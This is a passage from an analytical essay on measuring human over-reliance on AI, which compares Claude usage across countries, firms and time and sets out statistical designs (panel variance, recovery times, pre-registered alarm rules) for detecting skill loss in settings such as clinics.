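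Quicker firms can show where slower ones are heading if both are moving toward the same target. Suppose the share of tasks that firms would eventually delegate, given the systems on sale, rises by 2 points a month. A firm that adjusts with a return time of 3 months trails this target by 6 points, and one with a return time of 12 months trails it by 24. The slower firm reaches the quicker one's present level nine months later. But a snapshot can't distinguish a slow firm from one with a lower target. A hospital whose doctors must sign every diagnosis could stay the same 18 points behind a software company permanently.

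Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that Anthropic, as a company at the frontier of AI adoption, could be a "leading indicator" for the wider economy. Their evidence bears unusually directly on delegation. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their Claude agents produce would take half the working week, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead, and some of the output presumably goes unread.

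But Anthropic's own use of AI is still changing. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that its agents' working hours passed its employees' hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees, at least a sixfold increase in five months. Agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, so if those hours include the waiting, the ratio for active work is nearer 1.2. Setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, so a firm that copied Anthropic's arrangements in the autumn would have copied ones that soon changed.

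### Countries and months give different answers

The best available test is in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which compares conversations with Claude over time and across countries. As noted in the last section, delegation rose over time but was lower in heavy-use countries, so the two comparisons point in opposite directions.

The country comparison uses an index equal to a country's share of Claude conversations divided by its share of the world's working-age population. India scored 0.27 and the United States 3.62. After adjusting for each country's mix of tasks, Appel and colleagues found that each extra point on the index went with an automation share about 3.1 percentage points lower. At that rate, two countries with the same mix of tasks and the scores of India and the United States would differ by about 10 percentage points in automation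 share.

As a forecast, this implies that delegation falls as use spreads. Claude's user base was growing rapidly in 2025, yet delegation rose over the first eight months. The later editions complicate both findings.

| Conversations from | Whole task handed over, little back-and-forth | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
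| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

By February 2026 augmentation had reached 53%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, so the direction of the trend depends on which months an analyst compares. Part of the 2025 rise in automation may also come from a change in the Claude model that classifies the conversations. When Appel and colleagues ran the August conversations through an older model, it classified 45% as automation instead of 49%, which would halve the increase since January.

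From August to November, the change over time matched the country comparison, but this only weakly supports using country comparisons in place of a time series. The January 2026 edition suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have made users more collaborative. Features that reach users everywhere at about the same time could cause a change over time, but they can't explain why countries differed in August.

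The country pattern held in the January edition but was not significant among US states. There are only 50 states, and their incomes differ less than those of countries, so a real relation could have gone undetected. But Claude use varied widely across the states, with the index running from 0.21 to 3.82 in August. If using Claude more were enough to make people delegate less, the pattern should probably have appeared among the states too. Income, or something that goes with it, is a likelier cause. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic published in June 2026, people in high-income countries estimated the share of their work that AI could do at about 10 points lower than people elsewhere did.

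Stage can also mean how experienced an individual user is. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users in February 2026. The longer-standing users handed over whole tasks much less often and collaborated with Claude more. This counts against Appel and colleagues' suggestion that automation rates might be high in countries where few people use Claude because early adopters automate more.

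The comparison leaves out people who stopped using Claude, so it does not show that experience makes people delegate less. Suppose 100 people start using Claude, half of them delegating 20% of their tasks and half 40%, for an average of 30%. A year later, 40 of the first group and 20 of the second still use it. The average among those who remain is 27%, although none of them delegates a smaller share than before.

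Delegation has also been moving out of the conversations that these comparisons count. Coding work shifted during the winter from Claude's chat product to Claude Code, an agent for programmers. For a blog post or article, the median chat takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has one human prompt. The gap in autonomy persists when both products run on the same model, so the product seems to matter more than the model. Suppose 40 of every 100 chats in a country hand over a whole task, and 30 of those 40 move to an agent. The whole-task share of the remaining chats falls to 14%, although people delegate as much as before. High-use countries may have moved earlier, and adjusting for the kinds of task would only partly correct for this.

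So neither the country comparison nor the trend is a sound measure of total delegation. But together they show that an analyst in August 2025 who expected light-use countries to become like heavy-use ones would have been wrong about the direction of the trend over the previous eight months.

### Who starts first

Leaders differ from followers in ways that time will not remove. Across countries, income per person accounts for about 70% of the variation in Claude use, and 1% higher income goes with 0.7% higher use. If that relation also described change over time, India would need about 125 years of 3% income growth to reach the American level of use. AI use has spread far faster than that, so income must be mostly a marker of other lasting differences. Among US states, the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use, and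 using Claude for longer will not give a state more of these workers.

The same objection applies to treating Anthropic as a preview of other companies. Technical staff make up 56% of its workforce, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, and the company sells the product whose effects it is measuring. People Matters' *Anthropic's junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* notes that the figures do not establish a trend across the industry. Other companies also adopt AI in different ways. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes top-down automation, experiments that start with employees, and reorganisation of the whole workplace around AI, so two years of experience could mean something different under each approach.

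Within the United States, states that use Claude less seem to be catching up with the leaders. The gap between states shrank from August to November 2025 at a rate that would halve it in about eight months. Some of that was probably noise, because a state that scores high by chance in one sample tends to fall back in the next. Correcting for this put the halving time at about 18 months, and by March 2026 Anthropic had lengthened its estimate of the time to equal use from 2–5 years to 5–9. Countries, however, drifted apart. The 20 with the most use per person raised their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48% between November and February. Even if followers come to use AI as much as leaders, they may not use it in the way that leaders did.

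### Copying and shared suppliers

Followers watch leaders, hire their staff and buy the same products. This can make the leaders look like a better preview than they are, because followers copy a practice without going through the steps that led to it. A firm that starts with agents in 2026 may never go through the chatbot stage, much as the oldest forests at Glacier Bay probably skipped the alder stage. The firm's staff may then have had less practice at spotting AI's mistakes.

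Copying also makes the effects of AI look too small. If a new tool leads its buyers to delegate 10 more percentage points of their work, and rivals without the tool copy some of the changes using other software and delegate 4 more, comparing the two groups gives an effect of 6 instead of 10. Common shocks from a shared supplier cause a different problem, because an analyst may mistake them for a stage that each firm reached by itself.

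### If the world tips only once

Kulveit and colleagues describe firms, states and cultures that push one another towards handing over control to AI. If they are right, the system that could tip is society as a whole, and firms are only parts of it. Comparing parts of one lake cannot show the nutrient load at which the lake turns turbid, because that requires data from other lakes. Likewise, comparing firms could not show how much delegation would tip society, and there is no other world economy to compare with ours.

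The earlier model of exchanging cells, applied to firms, shows why studying single firms could then be reassuring for the wrong reason. Let x be a firm's excess delegation, meaning how far it has gone beyond its usual level, and let every firm also feel a pull towards the average of the others:

dx/dt = −λx + D(average − x)

If one firm among many lapses, the average barely moves and the firm recovers at the rate λ + D, but if all firms lapse together, they no longer pull each other back and they recover at the rate λ.

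| λ per month | D per month | Return time of one firm | Return time of all firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 2.2 months | 100 months |
| 0 | 0.45 | 2.2 months | Never |

A firm that wants to stop using AI for its accounts can hire accountants who still know how to do the work, because other firms and universities keep training them. An experiment on one firm would therefore show a quick recovery even when society as a whole was close to losing its ability to recover.

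How far the objection applies depends on what might tip. In the model by Huang and Vishnoi, each learner can become dependent on AI separately, so there are as many replicates as learners. An industry that depends on a shared pool of skilled workers may tip as a whole, leaving perhaps dozens of replicates across industries and countries. Control over states and culture, the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, comes closest to a single case. The widening gaps between countries in Claude use suggest that countries are not yet changing in unison, although use is only a rough measure of delegation.

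### Comparisons that help

Firms start using AI at different times, so a staggered adoption design can compare firms that have just started with firms that have not yet started, on the same dates. The outcome must be one that can vary in both groups, such as employees' skill at working without AI. Delegation to AI doesn't qualify because it is zero by definition before a firm adopts AI. If average scores on a test of unaided skill fall from 70 to 60 at new adopters and from 70 to 68 at firms that have not yet adopted, the estimated effect is −8 points. The estimate removes the 2-point fall from other causes, provided that the two groups would have changed alike without AI. Anthropic describes a related approach, which compares workers, firms or industries that are more and less exposed to AI to rule out causes such as trade policy and the business cycle.

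Earlier adopters make a poor comparison group for newer ones. If skill falls by 10 points in every year of use, a firm in its first year and a firm in its third both lose 10 points that year, so comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero. Firms that have not adopted AI will also become fewer and less typical. They are still common in the United States, where about three-quarters of businesses in the Census survey reported no AI use in early autumn 2026.

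Repeating the design for successive starting years would test the substitution directly. If firms that started in 2024, 2025 and 2026 all lose 8 points of skill in their first year, the later years of the 2024 group are a reasonable preview for the other two, but they are not if the first-year losses are 2, 5 and 8 points respectively.

The nearest example comes from inside Anthropic. Financial Express reports that researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and compared them with 74 who did not in the same period. The adopters' code output rose sharply. However, the 74 may have had work that suits agents badly, and because all the engineers worked for one company, the adopters' extra code may have affected the others. The study also measured how much code people wrote, not whether they could still manage without the agents.

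Comparing firms within a sector removes some of the lasting differences between them. In August 2025, one in four US information businesses used AI to produce goods or services, about ten times the rate in accommodation and food, and that gap partly reflects lasting differences in the work these businesses do. But firms in the same sector also watch one another most closely, so they are less independent of each other than firms in different sectors.

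Units that stop using AI are especially useful, because the date and their starting date no longer determine their stage. Suppose two firms start in January 2024 and one of them stops for six months in 2025. In January 2026, one has 24 months of experience and the other 18. If the firms are otherwise alike and the pause did not undo what the firm that paused had learned, the difference between them is due to experience alone. A firm that stops for good also shows whether its old way of working comes back.

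Firms that would like to stop using AI, but no longer employ anyone who can do the work, are hard to find because neither Anthropic's comparison of long-standing and new users nor JPMorganChase's adoption measure shows who has stopped. In both, these firms appear as ordinary long-standing customers.

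## How would a panel-based warning be built and checked?

A warning about firms that can no longer do their old work without AI would need data collected for that purpose. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a cross-sectional early-warning indicator computed on AI use. Among the nearest proposals, Park and colleagues suggest watching for slowing down and rising variance in human skill. They use a panel of 15 countries, but only to estimate their model, because a single average series could not determine how fast people learn. Kulveit and colleagues list quantities worth tracking, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount AI systems spend without supervision, but they propose no statistic that should change ahead of a tipping point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that longitudinal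 studies might detect a loss of human control over military AI before the worst effects, but gives no method.

The closest calculation on real data comes from finance. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, compared the spread of returns among AI-driven investors with the spread among human-driven investors, using the holdings that 10,957 institutions reported to the US regulator between 2013 and 2024. In times of market stress, the spread grew 1.41-fold among human-driven investors and 1.08-fold among AI-driven ones, an increase not distinguishable from no change. They attribute the difference to AI-driven investors sharing signals and so making similar errors in both calm and stress. The sample has few crises, and Meng and Chen were testing a theory of crashes, not a warning. If they are right, spatial variance would hardly change in the group that AI makes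 fragile.

### Choosing what to measure

An early-warning indicator needs a quantity that fluctuates around a stable level, but most AI statistics climb. Better candidates are quantities that existed before AI and that AI could make worse. Park and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced doctors who used AI for 12 weeks to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Afterwards, their detection rate without AI was 21% lower. A clinic's detection rate in examinations without AI could serve as the quantity. It has a history from before AI, varies from month to month, and should recover after a bad spell. Clinics that use AI in every examination would have to do some without it.

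Studying monthly changes instead of levels removes the trend from a climbing series, but it also removes most of the warning. In the first section's model, the variance of the monthly change is 2s²/(1 + φ), where s² is the variance of each month's new noise. This variance falls as recovery slows, from 1.33s² when φ is 0.5 to 1.18s² when φ is 0.7. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model with a position and a speed. Near the tipping point, the φ of the position approaches 1, but the φ of the speed settles at a value that depends on friction and does not reflect the slowing.

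AI may also make units more alike. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine people asked ChatGPT to help them invent a toy, and all nine gave their toys the same name. If standard advice halved the strength of the random shocks, σ², while λ also halved, the spatial variance σ²/(2λ) would not change, although recovery would take twice as long. φ would still rise, so a panel should track both φ and the spatial variance.

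### From readings to an indicator

Each clinic's baseline is its average over the months before it used AI. The analyst subtracts this baseline instead of dividing by it, because early values near zero make ratios unstable.

The next step is to remove common shocks. A shock that hits all clinics equally doesn't change the spatial variance, but one that hits them unequally adds to it. If a new screening rule lowers the detection rate by 4 points at half of the clinics and by 1 point at the rest, it adds 2.25 squared points to the variance. The analyst can remove this effect by subtracting each half's monthly average from the rates at its clinics. Those averages contain the shared mode, so the analyst should keep them and track them as separate series.

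The analyst can then group the clinics by how long they have used AI, with those that have not started as the comparison. The analyst divides each group's variance by its variance before AI, using the same dates for the comparison clinics. If the variance has grown 1.5-fold among clinics in their third year of use and 1.2-fold among clinics that have not started, the excess to explain is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25-fold.

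### How many units?

A variance estimated from N independent units has a relative error of √(2/(N − 1)), or 20% for 50 units. Both snapshots in a comparison have this error, so the difference between their log variances has a standard error of 2/√(N − 1). A 1.5-fold rise in variance is a difference of 0.405 in natural logs, which equals two standard errors when N is about 98. If the shocks keep the same strength, that rise means λ has fallen by a third.

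| Fall in recovery rate | Rise in variance | Units for two standard errors | Units to detect the rise 80% of the time | Units per group for two standard errors, with an equal comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 322 | 631 | 644 |
| 33% | 1.5-fold | 98 | 192 | 196 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| 67% | 3-fold | 14 | 27 | 28 |

These numbers hold only if the readings contain no measurement error, but a clinic's detection rate contains a lot of it. With 100 examinations a month and a true rate of 25%, chance alone gives the rate a variance of 18.75 squared percentage points. If the real fluctuations have a variance of 9 that grows 1.5-fold, the total variance rises only from 27.75 to 32.25, and the analyst needs about 700 clinics instead of 98. With 400 examinations a month at each clinic, about 200 clinics are enough.

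Extreme values also raise the number of units needed. Bandara and colleagues quote the general formula for the variance of a sample variance, which depends on the kurtosis of the readings. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. With a kurtosis of 9, which is modest for business data such as spending on AI, 50 units give a relative error of 40% instead of 20%, and the same comparison needs about four times as many units. Correlated units also provide less information. If 50 clinics belong to ten chains of five, and clinics in the same chain have a correlation of 0.7, they provide about as much information as 17 independent clinics.

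Repeated snapshots reduce the number of clinics needed. When φ is 0.7, twelve monthly snapshots of the same clinics hold as much information about the variance as 4.6 independent ones. If measurement error is ignored, 22 clinics with a year of readings before the change and a year after would then be enough to detect the 1.5-fold rise. At the φ of 0.95 in the earlier example, the twelve snapshots hold only as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

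### What short panels do to φ

A short panel distorts φ. To compare clinics with different usual levels, the analyst subtracts each clinic's own average over the window. One very good month raises that average, and the clinic's ordinary months then look poor beside it. High readings seem to lead to low ones, which pulls the estimate of φ down. In 1981 the economist Stephen Nickell worked out by how much. With many units and T readings of each, the estimate is off by roughly

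−(1 + φ)/(T − 1)

With ten readings per clinic, the estimated φ is about 0.33 when the true value is 0.5 and about 0.51 when it is 0.7. Using ten thousand clinics would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the bias.

Both values fall by similar amounts, so most of the rise survives if the two windows have the same length. Windows of different lengths create a rise from nothing. With φ at 0.5 throughout, a window of 10 readings gives 0.33 and a window of 30 gives 0.45, so a panel that adds a reading every month would show φ climbing steadily. Turning the formula round corrects most of the error:

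φ = (estimate × (T − 1) + 1) / (T − 2)

Subtracting a baseline from before the window avoids Nickell's error but introduces one in the opposite direction, so φ is overestimated. If the baseline is the average of five well-spaced early readings, its error variance is a fifth of the clinic's own variance. The same error enters every later reading and looks like a deviation that never fades, so a φ of 0.5 is estimated as 0.58 and a φ of 0.7 as 0.75. If the clinic's usual level has also drifted since the baseline, the estimate is higher still, which produces a false alarm.

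Clinics also differ in how fast they recover. In 1995 the economists Hashem Pesaran and Ron Smith showed that pooling units with different dynamics can give misleading estimates, however long the panel is. If half the clinics have a φ of 0.3 and half a φ of 0.9, the average is 0.6, but the pooled estimate is 0.80 because the slow clinics vary more and so get nearly five times as much weight. If the faster half then slows to a φ of 0.5, the average rises to 0.7, but the pooled estimate rises only to 0.82.

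Pesaran and Smith's remedy was to estimate each unit separately and average the results. In a short panel this makes the first error worse. The estimate of φ from a single series with an estimated average is too low by about (1 + 3φ)/T, or 0.25 when φ is 0.5 and there are ten readings. A compromise is to pool only clinics that are alike, for example in size and staffing, and to keep the groups the same throughout.

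### Timing the recovery instead

Instead of following φ for years, an analyst can measure how long a system takes to recover after a known event, which Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023) also recommends for social systems. The best attempt at this in a market for new technology is Boulton, Buxton and Lenton's *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (2025). It studied the share of daily traffic on Auto Trader, a British car-selling website, that went to adverts for electric vehicles between 2018 and July 2023, and treated the dominance of petrol and diesel cars as the settled state. This share spiked after five events, including government announcements of a ban on new petrol cars, a fuel shortage and two jumps in fuel prices, and then fell back.

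Boulton and colleagues measured how many days each spike took to fall 75% of the way back to its earlier level. The return took more than six times as long after the fuel-price jump of June 2022 as after the announcement of November 2020. They acknowledge that five events are too few to test the trend, but φ and the variance of the daily series also rose. Both can rise for other reasons, so the researchers cite Norway, whose car market has already switched to electric vehicles, as separate evidence that a tipping point is possible. When they split the British data into price bands, the indicators rose in most bands below about £60,000, though few of the rises were significant on their own.

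A rising settled level can lengthen these return times even if recovery is no slower. If interest spikes from 2% to 6% and fades with a return time of 10 days, it reaches 3%, the 75% recovery mark, after 14 days. If the settled level has meanwhile risen to 2.5%, reaching 3% takes 19 days. A panel can reduce this problem by comparing each disturbed unit with similar units that were undisturbed on the same dates.

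For the clinics, the disturbance could be a free trial of an AI system, which lowers unaided detection and ends on a different date at each clinic. The analyst would measure how long the detection rate takes to recover after the trial ends. Data from a single clinic are too noisy for this, because a 21% fall from a rate of 25% is about 5 percentage points and the monthly sampling error is 4.3 points. Averaging 50 clinics, aligned by months since their trials ended, cuts that error to 0.6 points.

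With a year of readings after each trial, about 60 trials in an early period and 60 in a later one would be enough to detect, at two standard errors, an increase in return time from 3 months to 4.5. This rough calculation treats the noise as independent from month to month and the initial loss as known. A comparison of two snapshots needs 700 clinics to detect the same loss of recovery. The panel method also does not depend on the strength of everyday shocks, but it needs a steady supply of interruptions that clinics did not choose because of their own difficulties. Clinics that let a trial lapse may be the ones that relied on it least.

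### Using what is already known about the system

A further way to save data is to write down the system's structure. Lade and Gross (2011), in *Early warning signals for critical transitions*, do this with a generalised model, which states what flows into and out of a quantity without giving formulas for the flows. For a population X with gains G(X) and losses L(X), the recovery rate is

λ = L′(X) − G′(X)

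which is the amount by which losses outgrow gains when the population is slightly too large. If deaths take a fixed share of the population, L′ is the death rate, and at rest this equals births per head. G′ comes from comparing births at two dates.

In the equations that Lade and Gross simulated, a rising death rate lowers the resting population from 2.215 to 2.000 and births from 16.61 to 16.00, a slope of 2.8 births per unit of population. Births per head are then 8.0, and subtracting the slope gives a λ of about 5.2. Nearer the tipping point, the population falls from 1.381 to 1.224 and births from 13.12 to 11.99. The slope is now 7.2 and births per head are 9.8, so λ is about 2.6.

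With noise added, Lade and Gross could detect the approaching tipping point from 15 observations of the population and its births. They also tested yearly data from a more detailed fishery simulation that their model described only roughly. The warning came early, possibly too early, whereas the variance of the same data rose only during or after the collapse.

A version for AI could track the number of doctors in a region who can work without it. If 10% of them leave each year, and a region with one fewer such doctor trains 0.04 fewer newcomers a year, the recovery rate λ is 0.10 − 0.04, or 0.06 a year. If the 0.04 rose to 0.09, λ would fall to 0.01, and a shortage would take 100 years to fade instead of about 17. Staff records could supply both numbers without decades of data on fluctuations. But estimating the 0.04 by comparing regions assumes that they differ only in how many skilled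 doctors they have, the kind of assumption that failed for ponderosa pine.

### Setting the alarm beforehand

Someone has to decide when a rising indicator counts as a warning. Kendall's τ, the usual measure of a trend, does not settle it, because it can come close to 1 when the noise merely grows. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, proposes a stricter rule. Theory predicts that variance follows the curve

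V = a/(u_c − u)^γ + b

as the pressure u approaches its critical value u_c, where a, b and γ are constants. After each new reading the method fits this curve and a straight line to all the variances so far. It raises an alarm when the curve's Akaike score, corrected for small samples, beats the line's by at least 10 at three readings in a row. Fitting starts with eight readings, so the earliest possible alarm comes at the tenth.

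The rule warned before the tipping point in all 100 simulated runs towards a fold. Its estimates of u_c were less dependable. In roughly one run in ten, the alarm came before u reached 2.4, and the estimate was well below the true value of about 3.08. Each variance in the simulations also came from 100 readings at a fixed pressure, far more than a monitor of AI use could collect.

The rule protects against false warnings when variance rises in a straight line, but not against those from every other kind of growth. In the earlier example of firms that adopt AI at different steady speeds, the curve would probably fit better than the line within about a year if the panel were large.

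An alarm can also come too late if the pressure rises suddenly. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, simulated a slow system that drives a faster one. If the slow system passes its own tipping point, warning signs typically appear in the faster one only for about as long as the slow one takes to tip, which can be much less time than the original pressure took to build up. Clinics would face something similar if insurers suddenly required AI in every examination.

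### Testing the warning

The outcome has to come from different readings than the indicator, just as satellite indicators needed measurements on the ground. Once a year, staff could look for growths in recorded examinations without AI, which would put no patient at risk. A clinic would count as having tipped if its staff still scored well below their old level after six months without AI. This outcome is useful because models make different predictions about it. Simple models of skill decay predict that the skill comes back once AI is gone, while the model of Park and colleagues predicts that below a certain level it hardly comes back at all. Somebody would have to arrange and pay for the months without AI, both at clinics with an alarm and at clinics that seem healthy.

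The study has to include every clinic from the start, whether or not it later loses its skill, because a sample of only the clinics that lost it cannot give a false-alarm rate. If 59 clinics keep their skill and none sets off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. If 25 clinics lose their skill, the estimated share that had a warning is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Ashwin and colleagues score warnings by hits and false alarms within a set time horizon. The same rule would suit the clinics, because an alarm ten years before a loss of skill should not count as a hit.

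The analyst also needs to know how often the whole procedure raises an alarm by chance. Boulton and colleagues shuffled their daily series 10,000 times, which destroys its memory, but a market with constant memory is the fairer comparison when the claim is that memory rose. In a panel, the analyst can instead randomly reassign the starting dates among the clinics. This breaks only the link between the readings and the time since adoption, leaving every clinic's readings and every common shock unchanged. It works if early and late starters are otherwise alike. To guard against other causes, the analyst can compute the same indicator on placebo quantities that AI should not affect, such as missed appointments. If the indicator rises more for detection rates than for each of 19 placebos, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 20.

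Before collecting data, researchers should run the same procedure on simulated clinics that take up AI at different speeds and never tip. If it raises an alarm in more than one run in 20, they should change the design. They should then publish the quantity, the window length, the groups and the alarm rule, and not change them afterward. They can set the threshold on one set of clinics and test it on another, but the second set should come from another country or a later period, because two halves of the same country share the same shocks.

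The pass mark also needs to be set. In a study of 300 clinics of which 30 lose their skill, a reasonable standard is that the method warns at 18 or more of those 30 and at no more than 27 of the other 270. A warning would then be right at least 40% of the time, compared with 10% for a clinic picked at random. The method would fail if it warned at half of each group (15 of the 30 and 135 of the 270), because the warnings would carry no information. It would also fail if the placebo quantities rose as much as the detection rates did, or if the clinics with rising indicators recovered as fast as the others after their trials ended.

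Losses of skill without an earlier rise in the indicator would be harder to interpret. *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a sharp boundary between lasting skill and lasting reliance, and a clinic that starts on the reliance side would decline without critical slowing down first. Such cases wouldn't refute the theory of critical slowing down, but the warning would be useless for those clinics. If no clinic loses its skill during the study, the researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate but not how many losses the alarm would catch.
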